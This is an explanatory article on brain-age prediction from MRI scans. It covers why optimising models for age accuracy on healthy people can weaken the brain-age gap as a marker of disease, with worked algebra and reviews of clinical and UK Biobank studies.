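# When higher benchmark accuracy makes a model worse at its real purpose: the case of brain age

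## What is the brain-age gap, and what do clinicians want from it?

Brain age is the age that a statistical model predicts for a person from a scan of their brain. Researchers train these models on scans of people whose chronological age, the time since birth, they already know. Nobody needs the prediction for its own sake, since a patient's date of birth is in the file. What neurologists and psychiatrists want is the difference between the two numbers, the brain-age gap:

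brain-age gap = brain age − chronological age

Suppose a model predicts 67 for a woman of 60. Her gap is +7 years, which means that her scan looks more like those of typical 67-year-olds than like those of people her own age. Researchers usually read a positive gap as a sign of disease or of unusually fast ageing, and a negative one as a sign that the brain has kept well. (Papers also write "brain-PAD", "brain age delta" or "BrainAGE score" for the same subtraction.)

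The idea depends on ageing and disease changing the brain in similar ways. *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro, 2025) compared the average thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 206 healthy older people, 372 people with mild cognitive impairment (measurable trouble with memory or thinking, short of dementia) and 118 people with Alzheimer's disease. Thickness fell with age in every group, and the Alzheimer's patients had the thinnest cortex. A model that has learned what ageing does to a brain should therefore tend to overestimate an Alzheimer's patient's age.

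### From a scan to a predicted age

The usual input is a T1-weighted MRI scan, the standard structural scan, which shows grey matter, white matter and fluid in different shades. Some neural networks take the image more or less raw. Other models use measurements from software that divides the brain into regions using an atlas and calculates each region's volume or cortical thickness. Sihag and colleagues used 68 thickness values per person. Liang, Pearlson and colleagues (2026), in *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders*, used the grey-matter volume of 1,016 regions.

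Researchers then assemble a reference cohort, a large group of presumed healthy people, and fit a regression: a procedure that adjusts the model until its predictions for the cohort come as close as possible to their chronological ages. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum,

predicted age = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are a person's measurements and training sets the constant b and the weights w. The model in *Brain age as a biomarker for pathological versus healthy ageing* is of this kind. It adds up regional volumes and the person's sex, and the volumes come from software that regulators have already cleared for clinical use.

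With a thousand noisy measurements, a model can easily fit accidents of the reference cohort that hold for nobody else. Regularisation guards against this with a penalty on large weights. A common form of it makes training minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared weights)

so that a larger λ forces smaller weights. Researchers normally choose the λ that gives the best age predictions for people the model has not seen. Past that point the model is over-regularised, and its age predictions get worse again.

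Chronological age is the model's training target, the quantity it learns to predict. To see how well it has learned, researchers run it on healthy people whom they kept out of training and compute the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss in years:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_N|) / N

Here e is a person's predicted age minus their chronological age, and N is the number of people. Errors of +7, −2 and +3 years give an MAE of (7 + 2 + 3)/3 = 4 years. Doering, Hoenig and colleagues (2025) write in *When Age Is More Than a Number* that an MAE under 5 years is generally acceptable for a model that covers the adult lifespan.

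De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, trained models on two population datasets and found that the MAE drops when the sample spans fewer years, because no prediction can then be very far from the true age. Liang and colleagues' models were off by 1.37 years on average for healthy people aged 7 to 22 and by 4.56 years for healthy people aged 15 to 65, but that doesn't mean the model for the younger group is three times as good.

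### Correcting the gap for age

Brain-age models typically overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people. De Lange and colleagues explain this with a limiting case in which scans carry no information about age. A model would then keep its errors small by predicting the cohort's middle age for everybody. If the cohort centres on 60, a 45-year-old gets a gap of +15 and a 75-year-old a gap of −15, although the model has learned nothing about either brain. Real scans carry imperfect information about age, so predictions shrink part of the way toward the mean.

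*Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging* (Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2019) traces the shrinkage to several sources. Regularisation pulls the weights toward zero, and measurement noise and the hard age limits that most studies set for recruitment have a similar effect. The bias distorts later analyses. If the gap still depends on age, and a researcher correlates it with memory scores, which also depend on age, the correlation may reflect only the participants' differences in age.

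The standard remedy, age-bias correction, is a straight line. Researchers plot the raw gap against chronological age in the reference cohort, fit

raw gap ≈ α × chronological age + β

and subtract the line's value from each new person's gap:

corrected gap = raw gap − (α × chronological age + β)

Suppose the fit gives α = −0.2 and β = 12. The line crosses zero at age 60, so the woman in the example keeps her gap of +7. A man of 75 with a predicted age of 76 has a raw gap of +1, but the line is at −3 for his age, so subtracting it gives a corrected gap of +4. A man of 45 with a predicted age of 49 has a raw gap of +4, and the line is at +3 for his age, so his corrected gap is +1. The correction therefore changes which man's brain looks more worrying, from the younger man's to the older man's.

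Some researchers skip this step and enter chronological age as a covariate in whatever analysis follows, which de Lange and colleagues show to be an equivalent adjustment. (Because the correction uses the person's true age, it also flatters any accuracy score that someone computes afterwards.)

### Measuring how well the gap separates patients from healthy people

Once everyone has a gap, a clinic will want to know how far patients stand apart from healthy controls. The usual number is Cohen's d:

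d = (mean gap of patients − mean gap of controls) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures the typical spread within the groups. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}. In Sihag and colleagues' example, the Alzheimer's patients had a mean gap of 4.66 years with a standard deviation of 4.04, and the healthy group had a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The pooled standard deviation is 3.36, so d is about 1.39. If the gaps in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen patient would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen healthy person about 83% of the time.

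How well the brain-age gap separates patients from healthy people depends as much on the spread within each group as on the distance between the group means. *Local Brain-Age*, which tested a model that predicts an age for every small volume of the brain, reported a mean gap of 4.34 years for Alzheimer's patients and −0.65 for healthy controls, a slightly wider separation than Sihag and colleagues found. But individuals in both groups varied by about 7 years around their group's mean, so the effect size (d) was only 0.70.

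Cohen's d also varies widely by diagnosis. Liang and colleagues compared patients with matched controls, adjusting for age, sex and scanning site, and found values of 0.97 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.53 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for mild cognitive impairment and 0.28 for depression. They could not distinguish the difference from zero for autism (0.06) or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.01).

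### What clinicians hope to do with it

Katja Franke, Christian Gaser and colleagues introduced the method in 2010 under the name BrainAGE, for Brain Age Gap Estimation. Their model predicted the ages of healthy people between 20 and 86 with an MAE of 5 years (Löwe, Gaser and Franke, 2016, *The Effect of the APOE Genotype on Individual BrainAGE in Normal Aging*). Researchers first used the method to detect disease. *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging* (Franke and Gaser, 2019) lists a mean gap of 10 years for people with mild Alzheimer's disease. During follow-up of up to four years, the patients' gaps widened by about 1.5 years per year, while those of healthy controls hardly changed.

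Soon after, in *BrainAGE in Mild Cognitive Impaired Patients*, Gaser, Franke and colleagues (2013) asked whether the gap could predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Of the 195 people they followed, 133 did. According to *Assessing brain and biological aging trajectories associated with Alzheimer’s disease*, the gap at the first scan predicted conversion within the first year with 81% accuracy, better than the volume of the hippocampus or spinal fluid markers, and each extra year of gap was associated with a 10% higher risk.

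Third, clinicians hope the gap could show whether a treatment works. Trials of dementia drugs mostly collect brain scans anyway, so the measure would add almost no cost. But Doering and colleagues found only one study of whether treatment reverses the gap in a neurodegenerative disease, a trial in which six months of bexarotene reduced the gap of people with multiple sclerosis by 11 months. They also cite an experiment in which one night without sleep raised the gap by one to two years until the participants slept again. A drug effect smaller than that of a sleepless night may still show up in the average of a large trial, but it would be very hard to see in one patient.

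### A memory clinic in Amsterdam

The best recent evidence on what the gap adds in ordinary practice comes from *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, 2026). De Vries and colleagues reviewed the records of 799 patients at the Alzheimer Center in Amsterdam, who were 63 years old on average. Of these, 387 had mild cognitive impairment and 412 had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they complained of failing memory or thinking but tested normal. The researchers computed each patient's gap from the first scan with two ready-made tools, BrainageR and the commercial cNeuro, and checked who later developed dementia. Over a median follow-up of 3.2 years and a maximum of 10, 235 patients did, including 196 of those with mild cognitive impairment.

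With BrainageR, each additional year of gap was associated with a 6% higher rate of progression to dementia, after adjustment for age, sex and a short cognitive test. Radiologists at the clinic already score brain shrinkage by eye on standard scales, and adjusting for those scores too reduced the figure to 4%. For patients with mild cognitive impairment it fell to 1%, which is indistinguishable from no effect, although cNeuro's gap kept some predictive value in that group.

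Among patients with subjective decline, the gap still predicted dementia. Each additional year of gap was associated with a 9% higher rate of dementia (95% confidence interval 3% to 15%). Compounded, a gap of +7 years would mean a rate about 83% higher than a gap of zero. But adding the gap to the visual scores improved forecasts only modestly, raising the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of risk, from 0.77 to 0.79. Where doctors also knew whether the patient had amyloid, the protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, the C-index was 0.84 with or without the gap. These results rest on only 39 patients with subjective decline who developed dementia.

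De Vries and colleagues suggest using the gap to reassure people. Among patients with subjective decline and a gap below −2.6 years, an estimated 99% remained free of dementia at two years and 91% at ten. These figures are high partly because few patients in this group developed dementia at all. A gap above the cutoff was a weak predictor of dementia, since at most 31% of those patients progressed, even by ten years. The cutoff was also chosen using the same patients it was tested on, and the clinic's eight scanners each shifted the estimates somewhat, so another hospital could not simply adopt it.

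Both tools predicted age less accurately here than in their published tests. BrainageR's MAE was 6.60 years, compared with a published 3.93, and cNeuro's was 5.23, compared with 4.40. BrainageR had the better published score, but cNeuro's gap was more strongly associated with later dementia (11% per year against 6%). cNeuro was also more accurate on these patients, so the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy helps.

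### Scored on small errors, wanted for its errors

Every use described above depends on the model's errors in predicting chronological age. A model that predicted age perfectly would give an Alzheimer's patient and a healthy neighbour the same gap, zero, which would be useless to a clinic. Yet researchers train models to minimise these errors and rank them by how small the errors are.

The healthy reference cohort is supposed to prevent the collapse. Developers want small errors on healthy people and large positive errors on patients, and to some extent they get them. Liang and colleagues' model had an MAE of 2.59 years for the healthy controls in their dementia sample and 3.36 years for the Alzheimer's patients. But models are trained and scored only on healthy people, so a change that lowers the MAE could widen the difference between patients and controls, shrink it or leave it unchanged.

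Accuracy at predicting age is in this sense a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the one that matters. A purpose measure would show how well the model does the job people want it for. Two examples are Cohen's d between patients and controls and the improvement in dementia forecasts at the Amsterdam clinic. Training a model for one objective when its users want another is called objective misspecification. Smith and colleagues warned of something close to it in 2019, noting that choosing the method with the smallest gaps does not guarantee the best results. Sihag and colleagues still find no firm relationship between a model's accuracy and the clinical value of its gap.

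## Why can a better age predictor be a worse detector of disease?

A model that predicted everyone's age perfectly, patients included, would be useless to a clinic because every brain-age gap would be zero. Researchers who build ageing clocks, models that predict age from blood, DNA or other body measurements, call this the biomarker paradox. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025) write in *Do we actually need aging clocks?* that an absolutely precise clock would help in forensics but would be irrelevant to health. According to Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, clocks that use chemical marks on DNA could become nearly perfect with a large enough training sample, and would then lose all signal about biological ageing.

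A model at the other extreme predicts the same age for everyone. Its raw gaps form a straight line when plotted against chronological age. Age-bias correction subtracts this line, so every corrected gap is also zero.

(Without the correction, a bad model can look good. Tetereva and Pat, in *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition*, trained 26 models on different kinds of brain scan from adults aged 36 to 100. The raw gaps of the less accurate models explained more of the differences in fluid cognition, meaning abilities such as memory, attention and processing speed. But those gaps were largely chronological age in disguise, and after correction the advantage disappeared.)

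Models between these extremes can separate patients from controls, so usefulness must peak somewhere in that range. This argument isn't enough to locate the peak, and a model with an MAE of four years might be on either side of it.

A model that predicted age perfectly for healthy people but not for patients would be an exception. Every control would have a gap of zero, so a gap of even half a year would mark someone as ill. The model would have an MAE of zero on healthy people and still be an ideal detector. Tetereva and Pat accept that studies of patients and controls differ from their own in this respect. In such studies, a model may predict age well for controls and badly for patients, and researchers use those poor predictions to detect an anomaly.

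So accuracy on healthy people need not destroy the signal. Whether it does depends on how the model becomes accurate.

### A model with two features

In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity for disease*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) propose that training keeps the average error small by putting the most weight on features that follow age closely and vary little among people of the same age. In their account, features that vary more get less weight, and these are often the features that disease affects most. They offer this explanation of their results in words. The algebra below shows when it holds, using an illustrative model with arbitrary numbers.

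Take two brain measurements, each converted into years, so that a person whose measurement is typical of 64-year-olds scores 64. In healthy people each one equals chronological age plus noise:

x₁ = age + e₁
x₂ = age + e₂

"Noise" here means everything that makes people of the same age differ, from natural variation to measurement error. It averages zero and follows a bell curve, with variance v₁ for x₁ and v₂ for x₂, and is independent between the two measurements. Disease adds δ years to x₂ but does not change x₁, so x₁ is the stable feature and x₂ is the sensitive one.

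The model predicts age as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let the weights add up to 1, so that the prediction is right on average at every age. (Real regressions break this rule slightly, which turns out not to matter.) Subtracting age leaves the gap:

gap for a healthy person = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂
gap for a patient = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₂δ

The patients' mean gap is therefore w₂δ, and in both groups the gap varies around its mean with variance w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂. Training on healthy people makes this variance as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives

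w₁ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)
w₂ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

Each feature's weight is proportional to one divided by its own noise variance, so the noisier feature counts for less. With these weights the variance of the gap is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Dividing the patients' mean gap by the square root of that variance gives Cohen's d:

d = δ √( v₁ / (v₂(v₁ + v₂)) )

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation (SD) of 3 years for the stable feature and 6 years for the sensitive one, and disease adds 6 years to the sensitive feature. The noise variances are 9 and 36, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Without noise, a 70-year-old patient has x₁ = 70 and x₂ = 76, and the model predicts 71.2, so 6 years of damage produce a gap of 1.2 years. The gap's SD is 2.7 years, so d is 0.45. For a bell curve, the MAE is about 0.8 times the SD, or 2.1 years.

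Researchers could make this model more accurate by finding a better measurement of either the stable feature or the sensitive one.

| Noise SD, stable feature | Noise SD, sensitive feature | Weight on sensitive feature | MAE (years) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

A gain in accuracy can raise or lower d, depending on which feature it comes from. Cutting the stable feature's noise from 3 years to 1 reduces the MAE by more than half, but d falls to 0.16. The model can now predict age very well from a feature that disease doesn't affect, so it almost ignores the sensitive one. Cutting the sensitive feature's noise from 6 years to 4 improves the MAE only slightly, but d doubles.

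The models in the second and fourth rows have practically the same MAE, so nobody could tell them apart by their benchmark scores. Yet the second is nearly useless for detecting disease, while the fourth separates patients from controls almost without error. The fourth is close to the exceptional case of a model that is accurate only for healthy people.

Adding features works the same way as improving measurements. If the first row gains a third measurement that also has a noise SD of 3 years and is also unaffected by disease, the MAE improves from 2.1 to 1.6 years, but d drops from 0.45 to 0.33. A developer who adds hundreds of measurements because they improve age prediction may be repeating this loss many times, or may be adding features that are sensitive to disease and improving detection. The developer can't tell which from the age predictions alone.

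### Small gaps are not the problem

Training penalises the deviations that researchers want to see, and this is a common explanation of the paradox. *Aptamer-Based Platforms for Human Aging Biomarkers*, a review of ageing clocks based on blood proteins, uses it to explain why the clocks that predict age most precisely tend to be worse at predicting death. But the explanation is incomplete, because if training shrank everyone's gap between predicted and actual age by the same proportion, detection would not suffer.

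The two-feature model can show this if we drop the simplifying assumption that the weights add up to 1. In practice, least squares also pulls predictions toward the average age, so the weights add up to less than 1. If the ages in the reference cohort have an SD of 7 years, the weights that minimise the squared error are about 0.70 and 0.17, which add up to 0.87. After age-bias correction, each person's gap is 0.87 times what it was when the weights added up to 1. The patients' mean gap shrinks from 1.2 years to 1.05, and the SD from 2.7 to 2.3. Cohen's d is the mean gap divided by the SD, so it stays at 0.45.

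Some researchers undo the shrinkage by dividing. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, fit a line to the training predictions, with slope a and intercept b, and compute the gap as

gap = (predicted age − b)/a − chronological age

This stretches the gaps back to their full size, and d is still 0.45. (The MAEs given here for the two-feature model are all for gaps on this stretched scale. Otherwise a model could lower its corrected MAE merely by shrinking everything.)

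The harm comes from changing the ratio between the weights. The stable feature's weight is four times the sensitive feature's in the table's first row and 36 times in the second.

### When the best age predictor is also the best detector

Let disease affect both features, adding δ₁ years to the stable one (now a poor name for it) and δ₂ to the other. For the best age prediction, each weight should be proportional to

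1 / vᵢ

For the largest possible Cohen's d, it should be proportional to

δᵢ / vᵢ

Both formulas give less weight to noisy features, which is why age prediction is often a reasonable stand-in for detection. But the formula for age prediction does not include δ. The two sets of weights agree only when δ₁ equals δ₂, meaning that disease moves every feature in the same proportions as ageing does. If disease added 6 years to both features, the patients' mean gap would be 6 years whatever the weights. Every gain in accuracy would then improve detection, and the most accurate model would have the largest d, 2.24.

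The answer therefore depends on how closely disease resembles ageing. Sluiskes and colleagues describe a similar condition for biological age in general. Their identical-association assumption is that the features most strongly associated with chronological age are also the most informative about whether a person is ageing faster or slower than their peers. They tested what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial data with three markers. When the markers had the same association with chronological age as with faster or slower ageing, ordinary regression on age outperformed a crude rule that gave every marker equal weight. When the two associations were unrelated, regression captured only noise, and the crude rule did better. The crude rule also did better in their most realistic scenario, where the associations partly agreed, though they note that other values could reverse this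 result.

A developer cannot check the assumption from scans and ages alone. Sluiskes and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with two artificial markers. Each marker is the sum of age, noise and a deviation of the same size, but the deviation is the person's true ageing deviation in the first marker and irrelevant in the second. The two look the same when plotted against chronological age. Any method that learns only from age must therefore give them the same weight, although only the first is informative about health. To separate them, a developer needs further information, such as a record of who later fell ill or died.

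Sluiskes and colleagues had such a record for 2,267 people in the Leiden Longevity Study, of whom 309 died during follow-up. They predicted age from substances in the blood. Ridge regression, which uses the penalty on squared weights described earlier, used all 59 substances and had a typical error (root-mean-square) of 6.01 years. Ordinary regression on the 26 substances that correlated significantly with age had a slightly larger error, 6.18 years, but its gap was more strongly associated with death. A rule that gave all 26 substances equal weight also produced a gap more strongly associated with death than ridge regression's. The same was true for more than half of 1,000 sets of random weights, which kept only the plus and minus signs from the regression.

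The difference in accuracy is too small to show much about how steep the trade-off is. But the success of the random weights shows that, in these data, the direction in which a substance changes with age helped predict mortality, while the exact size of its weight added little or nothing. Sluiskes and colleagues offer the result as an illustration from one dataset of limited size.

In *The informative error*, Hertel, Frenzel and colleagues call the problem in the second row of the table conceptual overfitting. A developer adds a feature that is related to the training target through something other than the hidden trait of interest, and the model fits the target better while its errors become no more informative. Their example is body mass index, which doctors use as a rough guide to metabolic health but which also rises with muscle. A model that predicts body mass index from blood tests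 will be more accurate if it includes creatinine, a marker of muscle mass, but it will then reproduce the index's flaw of counting muscle as a sign of poor metabolic health.

Ordinary overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training sample, and developers catch it by testing the model on new people. That test can't catch conceptual overfitting, because the improvement in accuracy carries over to new people. Hertel and colleagues recommend choosing features on theoretical grounds where possible. They admit that this is often impossible with large datasets, and a brain scan with a thousand regional measurements is an example.

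### What a heavy penalty does to the weights

If training for accuracy gives the wrong ratio between the weights, a method that makes the model less accurate might happen to give a better one. The two-feature model shows how over-regularised ridge regression can do this.

Researchers usually standardise the features first, dividing each by its SD so that the penalty treats them alike. Schulz and colleagues did so as well. With an age SD of 7 years, the stable feature has a total SD of 7.6 years and a correlation of 0.92 with age. The sensitive feature has an SD of 9.2 and a correlation of 0.76. The features also correlate with each other, at 0.70, because both rise with age. If λ is the strength of the penalty per person in the training set, the standardised weights are proportional to

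stable feature: (1 + λ) × 0.92 − 0.70 × 0.76
sensitive feature: (1 + λ) × 0.76 − 0.70 × 0.92

The subtracted terms correct for overlap between the features. The stable feature already contains much of the sensitive feature's information about age, so regression without a penalty (λ = 0) sharply reduces the sensitive feature's weight, giving 0.39 for the stable feature and 0.12 for the sensitive one. As λ grows, the subtracted terms stay the same size while the first terms grow, so the correction matters less. In the limit, each weight is proportional to the feature's own correlation with age, 0.92 for the stable feature and 0.76 for the sensitive one, regardless of their overlap.

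Dividing by the SDs converts these back into weights on the original measurements, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.59 and 0.41. The sensitive feature's share has doubled. The corrected MAE rises from 2.1 years to 2.4, and d rises from 0.45 to 0.81. The maximum d for this model is 1.0, but reaching it requires ignoring the stable feature, which raises the MAE to 4.8 years.

Before correction, the heavily penalised model looks very inaccurate. The penalty pushes all the weights toward zero, so the model predicts nearly the same age for everybody, and its raw MAE approaches 5.6 years. But as long as the predictions differ at all, the corrected gaps keep their proportions, and d stays near 0.81. The value of d becomes meaningless only when the weights are exactly zero.

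A stronger penalty always helps in this example, but not in general. Schulz and colleagues tested heavy penalties on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that d often peaked at an intermediate strength. The two-feature model produces such a peak if disease affects both features but to different degrees. For example, if disease adds 3 years to the stable feature and 6 to the sensitive one, d is 1.34 for the most accurate model, rises to 1.41 as the penalty grows, and falls to 1.40 in the limit because the weights have moved past their best ratio. The gain is also much smaller than before, since the effects of this disease are more like those of ageing.

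If disease instead adds 6 years to the more precise feature and leaves the noisier one unchanged, over-regularisation makes the model worse at detecting disease. d falls from 1.79 for the most accurate model to 1.18 with the heavy penalty. The penalty doesn't use any information about disease. It helps when disease mainly affects features that are noisy guides to age, which Schulz and colleagues believe is often the case.

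### Undiagnosed disease in the reference cohort

No real reference cohort is perfectly healthy, although the argument so far has assumed one. Schulz and colleagues excluded everyone with a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis from training, even if the diagnosis came years after the scan, but this doesn't exclude people whose disorders were never diagnosed. They also note that many disorders are the far end of a continuous range, so there may be no clear line between healthy and ill.

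Snel and Schulz give the example of a person with undiagnosed pre-diabetes who enters the training set as a healthy control. The model then learns to treat elevated glucose-related measurements as normal variation. In the two-feature model, let a share p of the reference cohort have the disease, equally common at every age. Some people's x₂ is now 6 years higher for a reason unrelated to age, which to the training procedure is just more noise. The sensitive feature's variance grows from v₂ to

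v₂ + p(1 − p)δ²

and its weight falls. With the original numbers and p = 10%, the variance rises from 36 to 39.2 and the weight slips from 0.20 to 0.19. Between patients and controls who really are healthy, d falls from 0.45 to 0.42.

That is a small loss, because a six-year shift from disease is already hard to distinguish from noise with an SD of 6 years. Contamination does far more harm to a good detector. In the table's last row, the sensitive feature had a noise SD of only 1 year, and d was 5.7. The same 10% contamination more than quadruples that feature's variance, reduces its weight from 0.90 to 0.68 and lowers d to 3.5. So a few undetected patients do the most damage to the models closest to the ideal, those that are accurate on healthy people because their disease-sensitive features are precise.

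This argument assumes that disease is equally common at every age. Most brain disease in older people becomes more common with age, so some of its effect on x₂ looks like ageing, which training rewards. This would offset part of the loss. Snel and Schulz call contamination a working hypothesis. They found that removing selected people from the training set increased d, which fits the hypothesis but does not establish it.

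### What the two-feature model leaves out

The algebra assumes that features change linearly with age, that disease adds the same number of years to every patient, and that the training set is large enough to determine the weights exactly. It also treats differences among healthy people of the same age as noise, although some may reflect different rates of ageing. It covers only models that compute a weighted sum of features. A neural network can build new features from the image, and Schulz and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism applies to such models.

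The least realistic assumption is probably that the two noises are independent. Someone with a large head tends to have large volumes in every region, so unless researchers adjust for head size, all of that person's measurements will look somewhat young. Suppose the noises in the original example have a correlation of 0.5. Then whenever the stable feature is a year too high, the sensitive feature is also a year too high on average, and it has further noise of its own. The sensitive feature therefore adds no information about age beyond what the stable feature provides, so the most accurate model gives it a weight of zero, and d is zero.

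At a correlation of 0.7, the sensitive feature's weight falls to −0.18. The model now uses that feature to cancel out noise the two features share, which helps it predict age. But the negative weight also reverses the disease's effect on predicted age, so patients look on average 1.1 years younger than healthy people of the same age. Negative correlations increase the sensitive feature's weight.

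A heavy ridge penalty is mostly unaffected by this, because as the penalty grows, the model comes to ignore correlations between the features. Its weights are still 0.59 and 0.41. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the penalised model has an MAE of 2.9 years and a d of 0.66, while the most accurate model has an MAE of 2.4 years but cannot detect the disease at all.

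## What happened when age prediction was deliberately made worse?

Two research groups have deliberately made brain-age models less accurate and tested how well the gaps between predicted and actual age separated patients from healthy people. Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2020), in *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*, stopped a neural network's training early. Schulz and colleagues (2025) mainly penalised the weights of a linear model more heavily than was best for accuracy. In both studies, some loss of accuracy went with better separation. Between the two studies, researchers debated whether a deliberately inaccurate model can be used to judge what is normal.

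### Stopping a neural network early

Bashyam and colleagues trained a network called DeepBrainNet on scans of 11,729 healthy people aged 3 to 95. It treats each scan as 80 horizontal slices, predicts an age from every slice and takes the median. When fully trained, it had an MAE of 3.70 years on people held out from training. When the researchers left a German population study out of the training data and tested the network on that study's 2,739 participants, the MAE was 4.12 years.

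They saved a copy of the network after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) and compared three of the copies. The loosely fitted copy had an MAE of 7.65 years on the training set, the moderately fitted one 5.92 and the tightly fitted one 3.70. They ran all three on healthy controls and on people with Alzheimer's disease (353), mild cognitive impairment (833), schizophrenia (387) and depression (204), and corrected the gaps for age.

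All four patient groups had positive gaps on average. The moderately fitted copy had the largest Cohen's d for every diagnosis, although its age predictions were off by over two years more than the tightly fitted copy's. We would expect this peak in the middle if usefulness disappears at both extremes of accuracy. Later papers sometimes simplify the finding. *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* (Dular and Špiclin, 2024) summarises it as better separation from looser models, omitting that the loosest of the three was not the best.

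Only part of the result is statistically firm. Bashyam and colleagues compared the three copies using a mixed-effects model, which accounts for all three having scored the same people, and found significant differences for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment but not for schizophrenia or depression. As they describe it, the test compares the distance between patients and controls in years, which a network can widen by spreading out everyone's gaps without separating the groups any better. Three copies are also too few to show where the best point lies between 3.7 and 7.7 years.

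Bashyam and colleagues blame the tightly fitted copy's weakness on undiagnosed disease in the training set, such as damaged small blood vessels or amyloid deposits in older people who test as cognitively normal. They think a loosely fitted network, by contrast, may estimate age from something as coarse as the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and so miss the subtler patterns that disease produces.

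The accurate network was still useful for diagnosis in another way. Bashyam and colleagues took their best age predictor, replaced its final layers and trained it further to tell patients from controls. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random control. For Alzheimer's disease the AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for a network first trained on ordinary photographs. For mild cognitive impairment the figures were 0.74 and 0.65. An accurate age predictor can therefore be a good starting point for a disease detector, even if its own gap is not the best one to use. The results don't show that the age predictor already contained the disease signal, because all the layers could change during the further training.

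### The objection about norms

In *From “Loose Fitting” to High-Performance, Uncertainty-Aware Brain-Age Modelling* (2021), a letter to the journal that had published the study, Hahn, Fisch and colleagues objected to loose fitting. Schulz and colleagues later summarised the concern as being that loose fitting is underfitting and may violate the principles of normative modelling. Normative modelling describes how a measurement varies among healthy people of each age, then measures how far a new person is from what is typical. A reviewer of *The (Limited?) Utility of Brain Age as a Biomarker*, an earlier version of Tetereva and Pat's paper, cited the letter in making a related point, that researchers probably train on healthy people deliberately so that the model can serve as a norm for comparison with patients.

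Suppose a half-trained network predicts an age of 67 for a healthy woman of 60. Her gap of +7 years comes from the network's poor model of ageing, not from her brain. If such errors are common, a doctor cannot take a large gap as a sign of abnormal ageing.

Cohen's d partly accounts for this, because errors on healthy people widen the spread of the controls' gaps and so reduce d. The moderately fitted copy had the largest d despite its larger errors. The objection therefore weakens the interpretation of one person's gap more than it weakens the finding that the gaps separated the groups better.

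Bashyam, Shou and Davatzikos (2020) answered the letter in the same journal with *Reply*. (The letter is dated 2021 because that is the date of the printed issue.) Hahn's group later built the kind of model called for in the letter's title.

In *An uncertainty-aware, shareable, and transparent neural network architecture for brain-age modeling*, Hahn, Ernsting and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 10,691 people from a German health study. It estimates each person's age and how uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty is high where the training data were sparse or where healthy people of the same age differ a lot. Hahn and colleagues divide each person's gap by this uncertainty, so a gap of +7 counts for less when the estimate is more uncertain. The network was also accurate, with a median error of 2.94 years at recruitment centres left out of its training data, compared with 3.05 to 4.25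 years for five standard methods.

The adjustment changed two results. The ordinary gap was associated with body mass index (P = 0.008), but the adjusted gap was not (P = 0.697), so differences in uncertainty may have produced the original association. Hahn and colleagues also compared 1,541 people who had depression with 1,612 people from the general population. The adjusted gap differed significantly between the two groups (P = 0.018), but the ordinary gap did not (P = 0.204).

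An accurate model can therefore become more sensitive to disease without a looser fit. But the gain was tiny in absolute terms. The published test statistics convert to a Cohen's d of about 0.05 for the ordinary gap and 0.08 for the adjusted one. Hahn and colleagues changed how they scored the gap without changing how tightly the model fit, so their result doesn't contradict the 2020 finding.

### A larger test in UK Biobank

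Schulz and colleagues used T1-weighted scans of 46,381 people from UK Biobank. They trained their models on 27,538 participants without any psychiatric or neurological diagnosis and measured accuracy on 1,000 other healthy participants.

The researchers compared three models. The simplest was a ridge regression on 1,425 ready-made measurements, including regional volumes, cortical thicknesses and surface areas. The other two were neural networks that used the images themselves, after software had removed the skull and aligned the brains. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 46.2 million adjustable parameters, builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of the image. The SWIN transformer, with 10.1 million parameters, belongs to a newer family of networks that can also relate distant parts of an image.

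The researchers then calculated Cohen's d for nine comparisons:

| Comparison | Sample size after matching |
|---|---|
| Severe stress in the past two years | 6,528 |
| Social support | 4,250 |
| Fluid intelligence | 3,285 |
| Depression | 1,146 |
| Sleep disorders | 1,007 |
| Alcohol dependency | 495 |
| Epilepsy | 327 |
| Bipolar disorder | 126 |
| Parkinson's disease | 95 |

Six of these are diagnoses that doctors had made before the scan. For fluid intelligence, Schulz and colleagues compared the top quarter of scorers with the bottom quarter. For social support, they compared people who could confide in someone almost daily with people who could do so less often.

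They chose the controls by propensity score matching. That is, they estimated how likely each person was to be in the patient group, based on sex, age, education, household income, neighbourhood deprivation and three genetic measures that stand in for ethnicity, and then paired patients with controls who had similar estimates. This makes it less likely that a difference in gaps merely reflects a difference in, say, income.

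### Ridge regression against the networks

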